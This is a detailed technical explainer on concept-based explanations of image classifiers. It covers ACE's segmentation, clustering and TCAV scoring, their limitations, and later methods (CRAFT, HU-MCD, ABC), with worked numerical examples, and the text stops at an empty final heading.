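# Unsupervised concept mining by clustering image regions: Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) and its successors

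## Background: activations, concept vectors and why concepts would be discovered

Concept mining is a method of explaining image classifiers. An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as zebra or police van, using millions of learned numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows. Researchers search the classifier's intermediate calculations for visual patterns that recur across many pictures, such as stripes, a wheel or a stretch of asphalt. A recurring pattern that a person might recognise is called a concept. The search is unsupervised, meaning nobody supplies labelled examples of the patterns beforehand.

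Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which cuts images into regions, passes each region through the network and groups the regions that produce similar activations. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty methods, credits ACE with the first unsupervised search for concepts spread over many neurons. Most of ACE's parts already existed, including the algorithm that cuts up the images, the clustering algorithm that groups the regions, and the measure of importance, which comes from TCAV, a method for testing concepts that people have named.

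### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional neural network transforms that grid in a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, often several hundred, and each filter is a small block of weights. The layer slides every filter across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, its activation map, with high values wherever the input matched the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, so it responds to combinations of the earlier patterns. The maps usually get smaller in later layers, and a single position in a late map summarises a large area of the photograph. The last layer computes one number per class,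 the class score or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights until labelled images score highly for their own class.

An image's activation at layer $l$ is the list of all the numbers in that layer's maps. A layer with 1,000 filters and maps of 8 by 8 positions gives an activation of 64,000 numbers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) write the part of the network up to layer $l$ as a function $f_l$ and the remainder as a function $h_{l,k}$, so that the score of image $x$ for class $k$ is $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. In a network without side paths, the later layers receive nothing about the image except the activation at layer $l$, so any information about stripes that affects the zebra score has to pass through it.

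The latent space of a layer is the space of all activations it could produce. Each image is a point in this space, and the distance between two points (the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates) is used to measure how similarly the network represents the two images. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in the final layers of networks trained on large photograph collections, this distance agrees well with human judgments of similarity. This agreement is empirical and can fail in particular cases.

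What activations represent also depends on the layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found mostly colours and textures in a network's early layers, and more objects and object parts in the late ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from activations. Colours were easy to recognise at every depth, while accuracy on objects rose towards the end of the network. Two images that lie close together in an early layer may therefore share only a colour.

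### K-means and super-pixels

Clustering divides points into groups whose members lie close together. The k-means problem, as Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, state it, is to place $k$ centres so as to minimise the total squared distance between each point and its closest centre:

$$\phi = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is the set of points and $C$ the set of centres. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so almost everyone uses a procedure that goes back to Lloyd's *Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (1982), a paper on signal processing. It begins with $k$ arbitrary centres and alternates two steps:

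1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Suppose the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 lie on a line, with starting centres at 1 and 2. The points 2, 9 and 10 go to the centre at 2, and $\phi$ is 113. Moving that centre to their mean, 7, lowers $\phi$ to 38. The point 2 is now nearer to the centre at 1, and reassigning it to that centre lowers $\phi$ to 14. The centres then move to 1.5 and 9.5, which lowers $\phi$ to 1, and a further round changes nothing.

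Neither step can increase $\phi$. A point that switches to a nearer centre contributes less to the sum, and the mean of a group is the position with the smallest total squared distance to its members. There are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the procedure must stop.

But k-means may stop at a bad division. Arthur and Vassilvitskii generated 10,000 points around 25 well-separated locations and asked for 25 clusters. Over 20 runs with randomly chosen starting centres, plain k-means ended with an average $\phi$ of about 48,000. Their variant, which favours starting centres far from those already chosen, averaged about 16. Plain k-means had merged neighbouring groups at the start and could not split them again. In concept mining, the same failure could produce a cluster that mixes wheels with headlights. The user also has to choose $k$, and $\phi$ is little help with that because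 it always falls to zero when there are enough clusters for every point to have its own centre.

K-means also produces the image regions. A super-pixel is a connected patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and unlike a rectangular crop it can follow a curved outline. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2012), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, adapted k-means to find such patches. Their algorithm, SLIC, describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and clusters the pixels of one image by the distance

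$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance on the image, $S$ the spacing of the initial grid of centres, and $m$ a setting that the user controls. A large $m$ gives compact, regular patches, and a small one gives patches that cling to edges. After about ten rounds SLIC hands any stray pixels to a neighbouring patch, so that each super-pixel is in one piece.

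SLIC is fast because it compares each pixel only with nearby centres. Achanta and colleagues report 0.36 seconds for a small image, against 178 seconds for normalized cuts, an older method. The user sets the number of patches directly, so they can cut the same image coarsely or finely. But SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position. A white shirt in front of a white wall may end up in the same patch as the wall, and a fine cut may separate a zebra's black stripes from its white ones. Ghorbani and colleagues openly accept that some segments (the image regions that serve as candidate examples of a concept) will be meaningless or will combine several things.

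### Testing for concepts that someone has named

Before ACE, researchers connecting a network's activations with concepts started from the concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels were drawn pixel by pixel. Their method, Network Dissection, examines one unit of the network at a time, where a unit is a single filter with its activation map. It marks the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and measures their overlap with each label. The overlap score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit that scores above 0.04 for wheels, for example, counts as a wheel detector.

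This ties each concept to a single unit, although Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several. They did show that single units match concepts better than random combinations do. When they randomly rotated a layer's latent space, which doesn't affect the network's ability to classify, the number of distinct concepts they could match to units fell by 80 per cent. Random combinations are a weak baseline, though, and the experiment did not test combinations fitted to a concept.

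Kim and colleagues did that in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They wanted to replace saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects the class score. A saliency map covers only one image, so a bright patch over a cat's ear does not show whether ears matter for classifying cats in general. TCAV lets the user test whether a concept matters for a whole class.

The user first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images for contrast. The network processes both sets up to layer $l$, and the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$, is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

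The next step is to measure what happens to the score of class $k$ when an image's activation moves a tiny distance along the CAV. This is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \sum_{j} v_j \, \left.\frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial a_j}\right|_{a = f_l(x)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th number in the activation $a$, and $v_j$ is the matching number in the CAV. Each fraction is the rate at which the class score changes with $a_j$, and the list of all these rates is called the gradient. The sum weights the rates by the CAV and combines them into one rate for the concept. A positive value means that a little more of the concept, as the layer encodes it, would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this holds:

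$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\right]$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, $N_k$ is the number of images in it, and the term after the sum sign is 1 for an image with a positive derivative and 0 for any other. If 45 out of 50 zebra photographs have a positive derivative for stripes, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a concept that barely moves the zebra score in 45 photographs does as well as one that moves it a great deal. The derivative also concerns a small nudge from where the image already is. It does not directly tell anyone what would happen if the stripes were gone.

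Even a random set of images yields a CAV, and a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" appeared important for zebras until this test ruled it out.

Their best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which they could check the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network might learn to use the photograph, the caption or both, and its accuracy on images without captions indicated which. The TCAV scores for the two concepts followed that accuracy closely. Fifty people who judged from saliency maps picked the more important concept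 52 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test was small, and the difference between picture and text is much cruder than most concepts a user would ask about, but few explanation methods of the time had been tested against a known answer.

### The limits of predefined concepts

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user chooses. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, that each concept needs examples collected by hand, and that people may fail to test the one that matters. For example, a user who tests stripes, grass and hooves for the zebra class will not learn whether the model relies on a fence that appears in most zoo photographs. Kim and colleagues had already named the automatic identification of concepts as future work, and two of them, Been Kim and James Wexler, later co-authored the ACE paper.

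A large labelled collection reduces this problem but does not remove it. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit which detects something absent from Broden will score badly, even if its meaning is clear. In their own check with human raters, among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network but only 37 per cent in the first. For that first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for the first layer to Broden having few simple colours and textures.

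Even when the concept is on the list, the explanation depends on which images illustrate it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (about 20,000 images) and Pascal (about 10,000). A simple method that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in each image explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets, including one neuron labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

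For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1. Both vectors still usually recognised their concept well within their own dataset, which is possible because many different boundaries can separate the same two groups in a space with thousands of dimensions. The low similarity is a bigger problem for the TCAV score, which depends on the direction itself. Two users who both test "ceiling" may be shifting the activation in nearly unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences between the datasets, such as dogs appearing in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

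They also question whether labelled concepts are suitable for explanations at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" assumes that the network recognises bathtubs and uses them to identify bathrooms. But when they trained linear classifiers on a network's features, the concepts were much harder to recognise than the classes. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each label is, the median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. Every concept in the "bathroom" explanation they examined was harder to learn than the class itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises the concepts first, though it could still use a rough cue for bathtubs that a labelled set captures poorly.

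Mining does without the list and the labels, but it still needs images, and the choice of images can still affect the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a network with images that resemble its training data. ACE's discovery images, the pictures of one class from which it mines concepts, come from the training set itself. With mining, human judgement comes later. A user of TCAV knows what "striped" means before calculating anything, whereas a user of ACE receives a group of image regions and has to work out whether they have anything in common.

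## How ACE mines concepts, step by step

ACE takes a trained classifier and photographs of one class, and returns groups of image regions with a score for how important each group is to that class. For the class "police van", one group shows lettering and another shows asphalt.

Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019) describe the settings in detail in *Automating interpretability*, an early version of the ACE paper which called the method DTCAV. They applied the method to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, and picked 100 of those classes at random.

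### From photographs to clusters

ACE starts from 50 discovery images per class. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked why 50 was enough. Ghorbani and colleagues replied that TCAV works well with 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and that a class's concepts probably appear in many of its images. That assumption is reasonable for a zebra's stripes but not for rare patterns. If 2 per cent of a class's photographs have a watermark, 50 discovery images will contain one watermark on average, which is too few to form a cluster.

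The super-pixel algorithm SLIC then cuts every photograph three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse cut can capture a whole face or a large part of a vehicle, and the fine cut picks up patches of colour and texture. Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC after examining several super-pixel algorithms because it offered a good balance between quality and efficiency. The three cuts often produce nearly the same segment twice, for example around a ball that stands out from its background. ACE therefore measures the overlap between segments, with the same score that Network Dissection uses, and removes likely duplicates before clustering.

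Inception-V3 takes rectangular images of one fixed size, while super-pixels vary in shape and size. To make a super-pixel fit, ACE paints everything around it grey, crops the picture to it and stretches the result to the full input size. The grey has the value 117 on a scale from 0 to 255, which corresponds to an input of zero for this network. The network then processes the resulting image, and ACE records the activation at "mixed_8", a layer towards the end of the network.

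Besides making the segment fit, stretching is meant to help ACE recognise the same concept wherever it appears in a photograph and whatever its size. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of two car windows that ended up in the same cluster, although one was twice as big as the other.

K-means sorts the activations into 25 clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not need the number of clusters in advance. Affinity Propagation picks some data points as representatives and groups the others around them. It typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which a second round of clustering then had to merge. DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. Ghorbani and colleagues report that k-means worked best after they trimmed its clusters, but they do not say how they measured this or give figures for the alternatives.

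ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre because k-means, unlike DBSCAN, assigns every point to a cluster, however far it lies from the nearest centre. Without this trimming, a segment showing half a fence post and some sky could remain in a cluster of wheels.

### How much the trimming removes

Segmenting each photograph at three resolutions gives about 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments, so 50 photographs of a class give up to 50 × 145 = 7,250. ACE then keeps at most 40 segments in each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total. If the overlap check removes nothing, this trimming discards at least 86 per cent of the segments.

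The overlap check removes some segments, so the true share discarded by trimming is lower. If the check removed half of them, k-means would receive 3,625 segments, and trimming would still discard at least 72 per cent. With the full 7,250, the average cluster has 290 members, of which the user can see 40.

Those 40 are also the most alike, because ACE picks the segments whose activations lie closest to the cluster's centre. If distance in latent space even roughly matches human judgments of similarity, the examples will look similar, whatever is in the other 250 segments. A page of 40 near-identical wheels shows that the network gives these 40 segments similar activations, but the rest of the cluster might contain more wheels, or headlights, hubcaps and dark corners of the road. A user could check by sampling segments at random from the whole cluster or by looking at those furthest from the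 centre.

ACE does not measure how much information it loses by discarding segments. If the network classifies police vans partly by something in those segments, ACE's output won't show it. In *CRAFT*, which presents a later method for mining concepts, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) raise concerns about the amount of information ACE loses in this step. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, which introduces their method, HU-MCD. Some discarding is hard to avoid because ACE has to put every piece of background in a cluster, and nobody needs an explanation of all 7,250 segments.

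The mix of segments also affects which concepts ACE can find. The finest cut supplies up to 4,000 of the 7,250 segments and the coarsest only 750, so small patches of colour and texture far outnumber large parts and whole objects. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed this kind of problem with the European gallinule, a water bird, and thought a segment containing the entire bird would have helped. They suggested tuning the cuts for each class, since a nature scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene.

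### Filtering and ranking

K-means always returns 25 clusters, even if the class has only ten patterns worth reporting. ACE therefore drops clusters that seem untypical of the class. A cluster survives if it meets any one of three conditions, which Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate with the class "basketball":

| Share of discovery images that contribute segments | Required size of the cluster | Example |
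|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | The ball, which appears about once in every photograph |
| 25% to 50% | More than 40 segments | Hands, which are visible in only some photographs |
| More than 10% | More than 80 segments | The crowd, which is rarely in view but fills many segments when it is |

The sizes in the table come from the early version of the paper; the published version uses 50 and 100. In both versions they are larger than the 40 segments that ACE keeps per cluster, so the filter only makes sense if it counts members before the trimming. A cluster can therefore qualify as a concept because of segments that the user never sees. For example, a crowd cluster might pass because it has 90 members, but the explanation would show only the 40 most uniform.

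With 50 discovery images, even the loosest condition requires segments from at least six photographs. This excludes incidental details, such as a distinctive hat in one photograph, and shortcuts that the network learned from a small share of the class's images.

ACE then ranks the surviving clusters by their TCAV scores. The 40 segments of a cluster replace the examples that a TCAV user would collect by hand. The rest follows TCAV, except that ACE calculates the scores on images of the class that it did not use to discover the concepts. The significance test compares each concept's scores with those of random vectors.

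Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) recommend more than 20 sets of random images in the instructions for their *ACE* code. Their example uses 40 sets to explain the class "zebra" at the "mixed4c" layer of GoogLeNet, so a user who copies it will not reproduce the settings of the Inception-V3 experiments. The code works with other networks if the user supplies functions that return a layer's activations and the gradient of a class score. Someone who can only send images to a model and read its predictions cannot use ACE.

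TCAV can be replaced in this method. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest either averaging a saliency map over the pixels of a concept's segments or comparing the directions of the CAVs for the concept and for the class. They told the NeurIPS reviewers that they chose TCAV because it is simple and turns a few examples into a single number.

### Three requirements and their critics

In the published paper, Ghorbani and colleagues name three properties that concepts should have if they are to explain a classifier:

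- **Meaningfulness:** an example of the concept means something to a person on its own, as a patch of stripes does and a single pixel does not. Different people should also give it similar meanings.
- **Coherency:** examples of one concept look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.
- **Importance:** the network needs the concept to be present in order to predict the class correctly.

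ACE cuts images into segments that are meant to be meaningful, clusters the segments and trims the clusters to make them coherent, and uses the TCAV score to identify the important ones.

The three reviewers disagreed about the list of properties. The first praised it as a concise statement of standards. The third found the properties "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous" and suggested cutting them to two or three sentences. This reviewer objected that "meaningfulness" relies on the words "concept" and "meaning", which the paper does not define well. Coherency also seemed to the reviewer to be a lower-level property than meaningfulness. The reviewer noted that cars, people, chairs and phones are meaningful concepts, but two examples of any of them can look very different. The reviewer also could not tell whether a zebra's pattern was supposed to count as a high-level concept or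 only as a texture. The summary of the reviews for Ghorbani and colleagues was milder, calling the list "somewhat vague".

In the car example, a method that requires visual similarity will tend to split "car" into front views, side views, windows and wheels, and may never report the car as a whole. This is partly deliberate in ACE, since its segments are mostly pieces of objects. But a user who finds no "car" among the concepts cannot conclude that the network has no representation of cars.

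The definition of importance has a different problem, which the reviewers did not raise. It requires that a concept be necessary to the network's prediction, but a TCAV score cannot establish this because it is based on small changes to the network's activations. A concept can have a high score without being necessary if the image contains enough other evidence for the class.

In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Ghorbani and colleagues promised to shorten the discussion of the three properties and move it towards the end of the paper, but in the published version it still comes before the method. The submitted paper had also presented ACE as removing the need for people to look for concepts. The third reviewer considered this unrealistic and harmful, arguing that segmentation algorithms can extract garbage, which nobody can use to debug a network. Ghorbani and colleagues agreed that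 ACE should assist human experts rather than replace them, and promised to delete the original sentence.

Ghorbani and colleagues also acknowledge that some clusters make little sense. They describe these as rare, and suggest that either the method is at fault or the network treats segments as similar when people would not. Across the 100 classes, none of the incoherent concepts was among the five most important for its class, which is reassuring for a user who reads only the top of the list. The low scores are harder to interpret. If a cluster mixes wheels with road signs, its CAV points towards some blend of the two, and a low score for the blend does not show that wheels are unimportant.

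ACE may also have the opposite problem and report one concept several times. In one class it found three kinds of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these differently or whether the three clusters should be merged. The fixed number of clusters makes such splits likely. K-means has to place 25 centres, and if water fills much of the photographs, spreading several centres over the water reduces the total squared distance more than giving one to a small object. Three ocean concepts may then reflect how much of the picture is sea. Duplicates also make the explanation harder to read, since a list of the five most important concepts might contain only three different ones.

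Ghorbani and colleagues point out that ACE can find only concepts that a group of pixels can express. It cannot find the number of wheels on a vehicle or the position of a rider above a horse, because neither corresponds to a single segment. ACE also resizes every segment to the same size, which deliberately discards information about where things are and how large they are.

### What padding and rescaling do to a segment

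The network receives a stretched segment on a grey background, and the activation reflects both the segment and the background. A round segment fills 79 per cent of the square around it, while a thin diagonal one, such as the neck of a guitar, may leave most of the square grey. The border between segment and background also forms a sharp edge that was not in the photograph, and convolutional filters respond strongly to edges. Two segments might land in the same cluster because they have similar outlines.

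Fel and colleagues warn that a fixed fill colour can bias the explanation. Grobrügge and colleagues add that many supposedly neutral colours are not neutral to a network. Grey fill gives the network an input of zero, but a network that has seen overcast skies, asphalt and concrete in training has presumably learned to use grey as evidence.

Padding can affect the TCAV scores too. According to the instructions for Ghorbani and colleagues' code, the random sets consist of images selected from the dataset, whereas a mined concept's examples are stretched segments on grey. The linear classifier can use the grey to tell the two groups apart, and the CAV may then point partly towards "padded image" instead of "lettering". The significance test does little to detect this, because its random comparison vectors come from unpadded photographs. The ranking may be less affected than the scores, because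 every cluster contains padded segments, although clusters of thin or ragged segments contain more grey than others. A simple control would be to use padded random segments for contrast.

Stretching distorts the segments further. A segment from the finest segmentation covers about one eightieth of the photograph, so a compact one has to be enlarged roughly ninefold in each direction, which blurs it. A tall, narrow segment becomes as wide as it is high. Stretching can also hide informative differences in size. A small patch of blue may be an eye and a large one the sky, but they may look much the same after stretching.

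Ghorbani and colleagues conceded to the NeurIPS reviewers that rescaling could add noise in some settings. They cited earlier work that found ImageNet classifiers fairly robust to changes in a segment's proportions. They said their own experiments confirmed this for ACE, but gave no figures in the reply.

In the supplement to their paper, Grobrügge and colleagues tested the effect of padding and rescaling more directly. They ran HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes with three ways of presenting a segment to the network:

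1. Grey fill, with the segment cropped and stretched as in ACE.
2. Grey fill, with the segment left at its original size and position.
3. A masking technique that blocks out the surroundings inside the network and uses no fill colour.

They then removed or added concepts in order of claimed importance and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy changed, reasoning that a faithful ranking should change it quickly. Masking inside the network did best, and the two versions with grey fill performed about equally.

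This tie surprised Grobrügge and colleagues. They expected a small segment left at its original size to do worse than one that has been cropped and stretched, because it is surrounded by far more grey. They infer that stretching must do harm of its own, and that size and proportions affect the network's response. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of stretching. The tie could also mean that the amount of grey makes little difference once there is any, and that stretching is nearly harmless. A fourth version, with segments stretched but no fill colour, would help decide between these explanations. The evidence on fill colour is stronger, because the second and third versions both keep the segment at its original size and differ mainly in how they hide the surroundings.

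### Later ways of cutting out regions

CRAFT avoids the grey background by cutting random square crops out of the photographs, instead of following outlines, and resizing them to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues justify this by noting that training for image classifiers now commonly includes random crops, so a crop, unlike a shape on grey, resembles the images the network was trained on.

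ACE mines photographs that belong to a class, while CRAFT mines those that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues stress that the aim is to understand the model, and that using only correctly classified images would hide its biases and failures. If a network mistakes ambulances for police vans, CRAFT's images for "police van" will include the ambulances.

Square crops cut across objects, so a crop of a wheel usually includes some road and bodywork. This would be a serious problem in ACE, because each segment can belong to only one cluster. CRAFT replaces k-means with a matrix factorization that describes a crop as a weighted sum of several concepts, so a mixed crop is less of a problem. The crops still need resizing, as Grobrügge and colleagues note, and a fixed crop size suits some concepts better than others.

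HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, goes back to outlines but gets them from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that draws masks around objects and their parts. It uses SAM's finest division of each photograph and ignores masks that cover less than 1 per cent of the image. SAM learned from masks that people had annotated, and is much more likely than SLIC to separate a white shirt from a white wall.

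As a rough estimate of the number of clusters, HU-MCD uses the average number of masks per photograph, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans in its experiments. Each cluster is a subspace with several directions instead of a single centre.

To avoid padding, HU-MCD adapts a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi. It sends the image through the network with a mask marking the segment's positions, and at every layer it discards values that depend only on the surroundings. The network can therefore process an irregularly shaped segment at its original size, without any fill colour.

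The difficulty is at the edge of the mask, where a filter covers some pixels inside the segment and some outside. Discarding these positions shrinks the segment at every layer. With 3-by-3 filters, it loses one position on each side per layer, so a region 20 positions wide would vanish after ten layers. Keeping them lets the surrounding pixels affect the output. Balasubramanian and Feizi solve this by extending the segment outwards with the average of its neighbouring pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues found this unsuitable for SAM's tight masks because it can blur away the object's shape, so that a car tyre, for example, might become a uniform dark patch.

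They compromise by running the first convolutional layer on the whole image and applying the mask afterwards. The first layer of ResNet50, the network they used, has 7 by 7 pixel filters, so a position just inside the mask takes in about three pixels beyond it. This preserves the outline of a small object, but with a large area of background, such as the sky around an airliner, it would reveal the airliner's silhouette. If a mask covers more than 25 per cent of the image, they therefore shrink it by the width of the filter. They admit that this rule is pragmatic and imperfect. An object that fills a third of the photograph would presumably lose some of its outline.

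SAM also changes what the mining is likely to find. Its masks reflect what human annotators thought worth outlining, which makes the segments easier to name. But the classifier being explained may rely on something no annotator would outline, such as a band of colour that runs across a bird and the branch behind it. SLIC's cruder patches lack this bias towards nameable things. HU-MCD therefore involves some human supervision, though it concerns the boundaries of objects and not the concepts of any particular class.

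In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026) object to both SLIC segments and random crops because neither takes the network into account. Such regions may split something that the network treats as a whole, or show areas that play no part in its prediction. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), uses the network's activation maps to decide where to cut the image.

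For each photograph, ABC collects the maps from the last convolutional layer and drops those that are zero everywhere. Many of the remaining maps are active in the same part of the image, so it clusters them by similarity and averages each cluster, which leaves three to eight combined maps. It then applies SLIC to each combined map instead of the photograph, again at three levels of detail. It picks the segment that best covers the most active 5 per cent of the map without including much inactive area, and crops the rectangle around that segment from the photograph.

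ABC's rectangular patches need no padding. ABC also avoids resizing them, because it uses a version of the network without the final layers that require a fixed input size. It averages the activation over all positions in a patch, so patches of any size give lists of the same length. This avoids the stretching in ACE and CRAFT that could put tall and wide examples of the same concept into different groups.

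ABC produces three to eight regions per photograph, far fewer than ACE, which produces up to 145, but it uses more photographs. Bianchi and colleagues used 500 per class, and Grobrügge and colleagues used 400. A pattern in 2 per cent of the images would appear in about ten of 500 photographs, giving the method at least some chance of finding it. Bianchi and colleagues report that processing took 20 to 30 minutes per class.

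They also address the two drawbacks that Ghorbani and colleagues had admitted. ABC discards a concept if the average cosine similarity between its patches is below 0.5, and it can merge two concepts if the similarity between their CAVs exceeds 0.85. The second rule might well merge the three ocean surfaces. Their experiments began with 7 to 20 concepts per class and ended with 4 to 12. However, the first rule favours tidy concepts, as ACE's trimming does. ABC represents each concept by the 50 patches that express it most strongly and tests only those for similarity.

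ABC cuts around active areas, which Bianchi and colleagues describe as the places the network pays attention to. This does not establish their claim that ABC ignores areas not used in the prediction. An activation map can be high because the network detects grass, even if grass hardly affects the class score. ABC does not use class scores until it calculates importance, after the concepts are fixed. It may also miss faint but influential patterns, since it cuts only around the strongest activity in each map. Like CRAFT's squares, a rectangle around an active area can also include much of its surroundings.

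Like CRAFT, ABC uses matrix factorization and avoids padding. If either method finds clearer concepts than ACE, the improvement could come from the regions, the factorization or both. The comparison of three masks in the HU-MCD supplement is more informative on this point, because Grobrügge and colleagues changed only how the network received the segments.

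## What a cluster centre represents as a concept vector

Computing a TCAV score requires a direction in latent space, but k-means returns groups of points, each with a centre. Published accounts of ACE differ on how it derives a direction from a group. Schwalbe describes the cluster centres as ACE's concept vectors, as does *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023).

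In the ACE paper, Ghorbani and colleagues use cluster centres only to choose which 40 segments of each cluster to keep. They compute a concept's importance from its example segments, not from the centre. One of their sentences may have led readers to treat the centre as the concept vector, because it describes TCAV as moving images "in the general direction of representation of concept examples". But for the details they refer to Kim and colleagues, who use the vector perpendicular to a trained classifier's decision boundary.

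The instructions for the released code are further evidence that ACE gets a concept's vector from a trained classifier rather than from the cluster centre. Ghorbani and colleagues ask users to supply sets of random images, and the code computes each discovered concept's CAVs with respect to those sets. Calculating a centre would need no random images. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) also treat ACE as a method that trains a classifier, which they replace with a faster calculation.

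ACE's scores therefore almost certainly come from trained separators. The description of its concept vectors as cluster centres has still become influential. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) test both k-means centres, which they credit to ACE, and linear separators as concept vectors. Results for such centres do not carry over to ACE's importance rankings.

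### Three vectors from one cluster

There are at least three ways to turn a cluster of segments into a vector. The simplest is to use the cluster's centre as a vector from the origin of latent space. Another is to train a linear separator between the cluster and other images, which gives a concept activation vector (CAV). A third is to subtract the mean activation of other images from the mean activation of the cluster.

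ABC uses this difference of means. It finds concepts by matrix factorization, but then sets aside the resulting directions and compares each concept's 50 patches with 500 random images. Bianchi and colleagues chose this method so that a mined concept and the same concept collected by hand would get directly comparable scores.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, so each activation is a point on a plane. Three striped segments lie at (6, 2), (7, 2) and (8, 2), and three grassy ones at (6, 5), (7, 5) and (8, 5). K-means with two clusters separates them correctly and puts the centres at (7, 2) and (7, 5).

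As vectors from the origin, these centres point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. This is how clustering can produce several concepts with very similar directions, a problem Bianchi and colleagues warn about. ABC merges concepts whose similarity is above 0.85. If it applied this rule to raw centres, it would merge stripes with grass.

Suppose the class score is the first coordinate minus the second. A step of length one along the stripes centre raises the score by 0.69, and a step along the grass centre raises it by 0.23. TCAV counts only the sign of the change, so both concepts appear to support the class. But the vector from the stripes centre to the grass centre is (0, 3), and a step of length one along it lowers the score by 1. The derivative in this example is the same for every image, so the TCAV score for grass drops from 1 to 0 when this vector replaces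 the grass centre as the concept vector.

A linear separator trained on the two clusters gives the same direction as the difference between their centres. Its boundary is the horizontal line halfway between them, and the perpendicular to that line points straight up. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) calls a vector that points from one concept to another a relative concept activation vector.

K-means separates two clusters using the difference between their centres. It assigns each segment to the nearer centre, so the boundary between the clusters is perpendicular to the line joining the centres. A user who treats each centre as an arrow from the origin ignores the direction that separates the clusters.

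The positive result for the grass centre is not a miscalculation. It compares grass, whose centre has a class score of 2, with an activation of zero, whose score is 0. But an activation of zero means that no filter responds to anything, and few users would have that comparison in mind. Other comparisons give other answers. If random images average (3, 4), for example, their score is −1 and grass looks helpful again:

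| Grass compared with | Vector | Change in class score per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero activation (the raw centre) | (7, 5) | +0.23 |
| Stripes | (0, 3) | −1.00 |
| Random images averaging (3, 4) | (4, 1) | +0.73 |

ACE and ABC both use random images for contrast, so a positive score from either means roughly that the pattern favours the class compared with an average photograph. It doesn't mean that the image would score higher with more grass and fewer stripes.

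### Signal and distractor

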